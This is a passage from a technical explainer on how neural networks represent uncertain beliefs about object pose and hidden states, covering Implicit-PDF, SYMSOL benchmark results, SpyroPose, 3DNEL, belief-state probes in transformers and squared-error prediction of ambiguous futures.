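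Implicit-PDF avoids choosing a formula for the distribution. Its network receives features of an image x together with a candidate rotation R, and outputs a single score f(x, R). To get a distribution, the program scores a grid of N rotations R₁, …, R_N, each representing an equal volume V = π²/N of the space of rotations, and computes

p(R | x) ≈ (1/V) · exp f(x, R) / Σᵢ exp f(x, Rᵢ).

The training loss is −log p(R₀ | x), where R₀ is the labeled rotation. Each picture has only one label, and nothing in the training specifies that the object is symmetrical. The network learns the symmetry because pictures that look alike come with different labels. For the square block, giving each of the four headings a probability of 25% produces an average loss of log 4, or 1.39. Giving one heading 70% and the others 10% each raises the average loss to 1.82, since the favored heading is right only a quarter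 of the time.

Murphy and colleagues tested this on SYMSOL, their dataset of pictures of simple solids. The first part has plain shapes such as cones, cubes and icosahedra, and the second has shapes with a small mark visible only from some directions. A method's score is the average logarithm of the density it gives to the correct rotations, so each additional point means a density 2.7 times as high. A uniform distribution over all rotations scores −2.29.

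| Method | Cone | Cube | Icosahedron | Average, plain shapes | Average, marked shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingham mixture, 2019 | 3.84 | −2.29 | −2.29 | −0.43 | 3.70 |
| Bingham mixture, 2020 | 0.16 | −4.44 | −2.45 | −1.48 | 2.57 |
| Implicit-PDF | 4.45 | 4.81 | 1.28 | 4.10 | 7.57 |
| Image to Sphere | 3.75 | 3.27 | 2.15 | 3.41 | 4.84 |
| SpyroPose, simplified | 7.62 | 8.63 | 5.23 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
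| Normalizing flow | 7.76 | 9.35 | 5.97 | 8.09 | 10.65 |
| Alignist | 7.81 | 9.95 | 7.25 | 8.35 | 9.54 |

The last two rows are from *Alignist* (Vutukur, Haugaard and colleagues, 2024), minus the 2.29 that the paper adds to every score. A normalizing flow learns to reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. Alignist uses a 3D model of the object to work out which rotations look alike, and trains on the whole distribution of those rotations instead of one label at a time.

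The 2019 Bingham mixture did well on the cone but no better than a uniform distribution on the cube and icosahedron. This is expected, because the mixture can produce ridges but needs a separate component for each peak. The later methods learned all these symmetries, but their results are only loosely comparable because some trained a separate network for each shape, the flow trained for nine times as many steps as Alignist, and only Alignist used 3D models.

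The marked shapes are more like the mug. When the mark on a cylinder is out of sight, Implicit-PDF spreads the probability over the orientations that would hide it and gives almost none to the rest. When a few pixels of the mark on a sphere are visible, it predicts a narrower range that still includes more than one orientation. Murphy and colleagues call the output "a sort of 'belief state'".

Ambiguous images also account for much of the apparent error on ordinary benchmarks. On ModelNet10-SO(3), a set of rendered furniture and other objects with one label per picture, Implicit-PDF's median error was 21.5° for its best guess, but 4.9° when the researchers counted the better of its top two guesses. The network had therefore often found both the right orientation and a similar-looking alternative, but had little basis in the picture for choosing between them.

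#### A Fourier series for a belief

Image to Sphere represents the distribution as a sum of waves. For a single angle θ, this means storing the averages of cos kθ and sin kθ over the distribution, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the square block, these averages are zero until k = 4. An embedding with enough of these averages describes the whole distribution, but a probe for the ordinary heading vector (cos θ, sin θ) reads only the k = 1 pair.

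Klee and colleagues use the corresponding waves on SO(3) up to frequency 6. Their network projects image features onto a sphere, then applies layers that are equivariant to rotation. They argue that this reduces the training data needed, because the network doesn't have to learn rotational symmetry from examples. Trained on 10,000 pictures of each plain shape, it scored 2.98 on average, while Implicit-PDF scored −7.94, far worse than an even spread over all rotations.

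That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of equivariance, because the Implicit-PDF networks in that test seem to have severely overfitted, according to Haugaard and colleagues. They trained a very similar network on 10,000 pictures of each marked shape, stopping before it overfitted, and it scored 3.95, against 3.61 for Image to Sphere.

#### Position and orientation together

SpyroPose extends these distributions to all six degrees of freedom. A uniform grid fine enough to be useful would have about 618 billion cells, so the program searches from coarse to fine. It first scores 576 large cells. Then, five times, it splits the 512 most probable cells into 64 smaller ones each and scores those. In total it scores about 164,000 cells per picture, and it processes 16 pictures per second on a graphics card.

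To score a candidate pose, SpyroPose projects 16 points on the object's 3D model into the image and reads the image features at those points. The simplified version in the table instead uses one vector for the whole image. On the same images of plain shapes, the simplified version scored 7.12 and the full one 8.97. A single vector can therefore encode a fairly detailed distribution over possible orientations, but local vectors allow a more precise one, as they did for the pose programs that match image patches.

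*3D Neural Embedding Likelihood* (3DNEL; Zhou, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2023) works in the opposite direction, from a proposed scene to the image. Its networks learn similar embeddings for each image pixel and the point on an object's surface that it shows. The program renders a proposed arrangement of objects, then scores how well each observed pixel agrees with the rendering in depth and embedding. Scoring many arrangements shows which poses are plausible for all the objects together.

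For a red mug, 3DNEL finds one pose when the handle is visible and a range of equally likely poses when it isn't. It can also track objects over time. In a synthetic video where a box of sugar slides behind a box of crackers, it tracks 400 possible poses, which spread out while the sugar is hidden and come together when it reappears. With 50 possible poses, it loses track of the sugar. 3DNEL's estimate of which poses are likely is the output of a search and doesn't appear in any of the learned embeddings.

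#### Newer estimators

Recent methods mostly draw samples from the distribution instead of scoring a grid. *SE(3)-PoseFlow* (Jin, Funk and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to output velocities that move random starting poses toward plausible ones. If the image is ambiguous, the samples end up at several different poses. On REAL275, a benchmark of household objects, 89.1% of the method's predictions were within 10° and 5 cm of the correct pose, compared with 84.0% for GenPose, an earlier sampling method. At the stricter limit of 5° and 2 cm, GenPose was better, with 52.1% against 48.8%. These figures measure the accuracy of the chosen pose, so they don't show whether the samples have the right spread.

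Jin and colleagues' program can also use the belief to move the camera to the viewpoint that should most reduce uncertainty about orientation, and to average the grasping motions suggested by the different possible poses. For a mug whose handle is out of sight, the average favors gripping the mug from above, which works wherever the handle is.

Other work adapts the method to the kind of ambiguity. *Corr2Distrib* (2025) derives a candidate rotation from each pixel, and the candidates cluster around the valid orientations. *Object Pose Distribution Estimation for Determining Revolution and Reflection Uncertainty* (2025) estimates only those two kinds of uncertainty in point clouds, which is a much smaller problem than estimating a full distribution. *Parallel Sampling of Diffusion Models on SO(3)* (2025) applies diffusion to the SYMSOL shapes, gradually removing noise from random rotations.

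### What an embedding can contain

An encoder that processes one picture at a time gives identical pictures identical embeddings, so its embedding of the square block can specify the heading only up to a quarter turn. If an object has a fixed symmetry and all the possible poses are equally likely, its pose up to that symmetry and the belief can each be computed from the other.

When an object's handle is hidden or the picture is noisy, the image leaves a range of poses possible rather than a fixed set of equivalent ones. The embedding would have to represent how wide that range is and which poses in it are more likely. Whether it does so depends on how the network was trained. A network trained with squared error on pose labels needs to represent only the average pose, while Implicit-PDF's loss requires the whole distribution. Most of the encoders discussed earlier were trained without pose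 labels.

Researchers could test whether a frozen embedding encodes a probability distribution over poses by training a small network like Implicit-PDF's on it, with the usual logarithmic loss, and comparing the network's output with the exact distribution. Simulated scenes make this practical because a program can work out which poses produce the same image. An ordinary pose probe can't perform this test because its average score would be the same for an embedding that encodes an accurate distribution and for one that encodes only the average pose.

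### Beliefs inside transformers

The best evidence that networks learn beliefs without labels comes from networks trained on sequences of symbols. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol produced by a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Someone who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state.

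If η is the list of these probabilities, seeing a symbol x changes it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1).

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. The 1 is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Consider a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit, where the random digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has three hidden states, one for each part of the pattern that could come next. Before seeing anything, an observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 0, it could be the fixed 0 or a random digit that happened to be 0. The fixed 0 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to a fixed 1 coming next and 1/3 to a fixed 0. If the next symbol is 1, the observer knows that a random digit follows.

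Suppose the observer instead sees 1 and then 0. The next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers now give 0 and 1 equal chances, but only the first knows its position in the pattern and can predict the two symbols after the random digit. A network that stored only its prediction of the next symbol would lose this difference between their beliefs.

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and a transformer with a 64-component internal vector. The exact beliefs for all possible sequences formed a fractal inside a triangle. A linear probe on the internal vector reproduced this fractal, and it also worked on the 80% of examples the researchers had held out. The pattern disappeared when they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences.

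They then used a process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the beliefs that the probe read from the network matched distances between the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. For this process, the probe had to combine all the layers because no single layer, including the last, contained the beliefs in linearly readable form.

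These processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. The experiments tested only whether the beliefs could be read from the networks, not whether the networks used them to make predictions. The linear format found in these experiments is not necessary for accurate prediction, because a programmer has built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without storing beliefs linearly.

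Later work extends this result. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) applied the same kind of linear probe to several network architectures and to processes that can be described more compactly than with a hidden Markov model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) looked for beliefs about a user's preferences in a language model that recommends flights. Its probes output a distribution over five possible values for each preference, and a probe for ambiguous pose would also need a distribution as its target.

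Representations of beliefs can be curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, a language model's internal states for bell-curve predictions with different averages and widths formed a curved surface, and straight-line edits distorted the predictions. A linear probe may therefore describe these states poorly.

If a mug's handle was visible a moment ago, a model that remembers earlier frames can estimate the mug's pose fairly precisely even though the current image doesn't show the handle. LeWorldModel's encoder can't put that estimate in its embedding, because it processes one frame at a time, but its predictor processes several. A probe for estimates about hidden objects should therefore read the predictor's internal states as well.

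### Why a joint belief may not split into parts

The toy car's class and distance are a small example of a joint belief. Two yes-or-no questions, whether the car is a toy and whether it is near, have four combinations of answers. The four probabilities sum to 1, so the joint belief has three free numbers, while two separate beliefs have only two in total. The third number captures the dependence between the answers. Without it, the perfectly linked answers look the same as two unrelated coin flips.

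A joint belief about pose records how the coordinates depend on each other, and its size grows quickly with the number of coordinates. If each of the six coordinates can take ten values, a joint belief has 999,999 free parameters, while six separate beliefs have 54 in total. A network with a few hundred components can't store an arbitrary joint belief in linear form.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks learn one joint belief or several separate ones. They ran five hidden processes in parallel, each requiring a belief described by two numbers, and combined their outputs into a single symbol from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data indicated that a symbol had five parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained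 95% of the variation in the transformer's internal vector, and the five beliefs were in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to read an embedding part by part. In that experiment, however, keeping the beliefs separate loses no information, because each symbol provides separate evidence about each process. The researchers also prove more generally that beliefs stay independent if they start out independent and the effect of each observation splits into one factor per process.

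A photograph often breaks that condition. The car's height in pixels depends on both its size and its distance, so even if size and distance were independent beforehand, they become dependent once the height is known. The same is true of a boat's length and heading.

The researchers replaced some of the symbols with random ones to test what happens when separate beliefs are not enough. A replaced symbol provides no evidence about any of the five processes, and the network can't tell for certain which symbols are replacements, so the beliefs become linked. The networks still began by using about 10 dimensions. They stayed near that number when there were few replacements, but later used more dimensions to capture the links when there were many.

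The paper interprets this as a built-in preference for separate parts. A simpler explanation is that separate beliefs account for most of the achievable accuracy, and networks tend to learn the largest effects first. Either way, an image network might learn separate, slightly wrong beliefs about class and distance when few images leave both ambiguous, and a joint belief when such images matter more.

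The two kinds of belief also differ in what a linear probe can recover. If a linear probe can recover the joint probabilities of class and distance, one can also recover the separate probabilities, because the probability of a toy is the sum of the probabilities of a near toy and a distant toy. The average distance is a weighted sum of the same joint probabilities. Linear probes for class and distance could therefore be as accurate as the image allows, even if the embedding has no separate component for either. But a probe can't recover the joint probabilities from an embedding that keeps only the separate ones, because it no longer contains the relationship between class and distance.

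### Two possible futures

A world model faces the same problem when the present doesn't determine the future. Suppose the next frame's embedding will be z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise. A predictor trained with squared error minimizes

p‖ẑ − z₁‖² + (1 − p)‖ẑ − z₂‖²,

and the minimum is at ẑ = pz₁ + (1 − p)z₂, the average of the two embeddings. If a pencil standing on its tip will fall left, with embedding (−1, 0), or right, with embedding (1, 0), and both are equally likely, the prediction is (0, 0). That could be the embedding of a pencil that is still upright, which is a future that won't happen. A decoder might draw an upright pencil or a blur.

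This can mislead a planner that compares predicted embeddings with a goal. If the goal is a pencil lying on the right, the squared distance from the prediction to the goal is 1, but the actual squared distance will be 0 or 4, averaging 2. The planner leaves out the variance of the outcomes, so it overrates risky actions.

In some embeddings, the average over possible outcomes still represents the uncertainty. Suppose the embedding has one component for each outcome, so that a pencil falling left is (1, 0) and falling right is (0, 1). If the pencil falls right 80% of the time, the average is (0.2, 0.8), which lists the probability of each outcome. Components that vary faster with angle also help. If an object is equally likely to face 10° or 190°, the average of (cos θ, sin θ) is zero, but the average of (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) is (0.94, 0.34), which identifies the pair of headings. So the curved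 embeddings that make straight-line edits difficult can preserve more information about uncertainty.

In models like LeWorldModel, the same squared error also trains the encoder. The encoder can reduce this error by leaving the unpredictable quantity out of the embedding, as LeJEPA's encoder does with variables that change too quickly. The prediction error can therefore be low even when the embedding contains no information about which way the pencil fell.

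Whether squared error leads to an average outcome depends on what the network has to predict. SE(3)-PoseFlow also trains with squared error, but its network predicts the velocity of a sample moving toward a pose. At the start, the sample could be heading for either of two poses, so the network outputs an average velocity. Later, a sample close to one pose is almost certainly heading there, so the average velocity points to that pose. Each sample ends at a plausible pose, and the set of samples represents the belief. A world model that generated several possible next embeddings this way could keep both of the pencil's futures, but someone reading its predictions would have to examine many samples instead of one vector.
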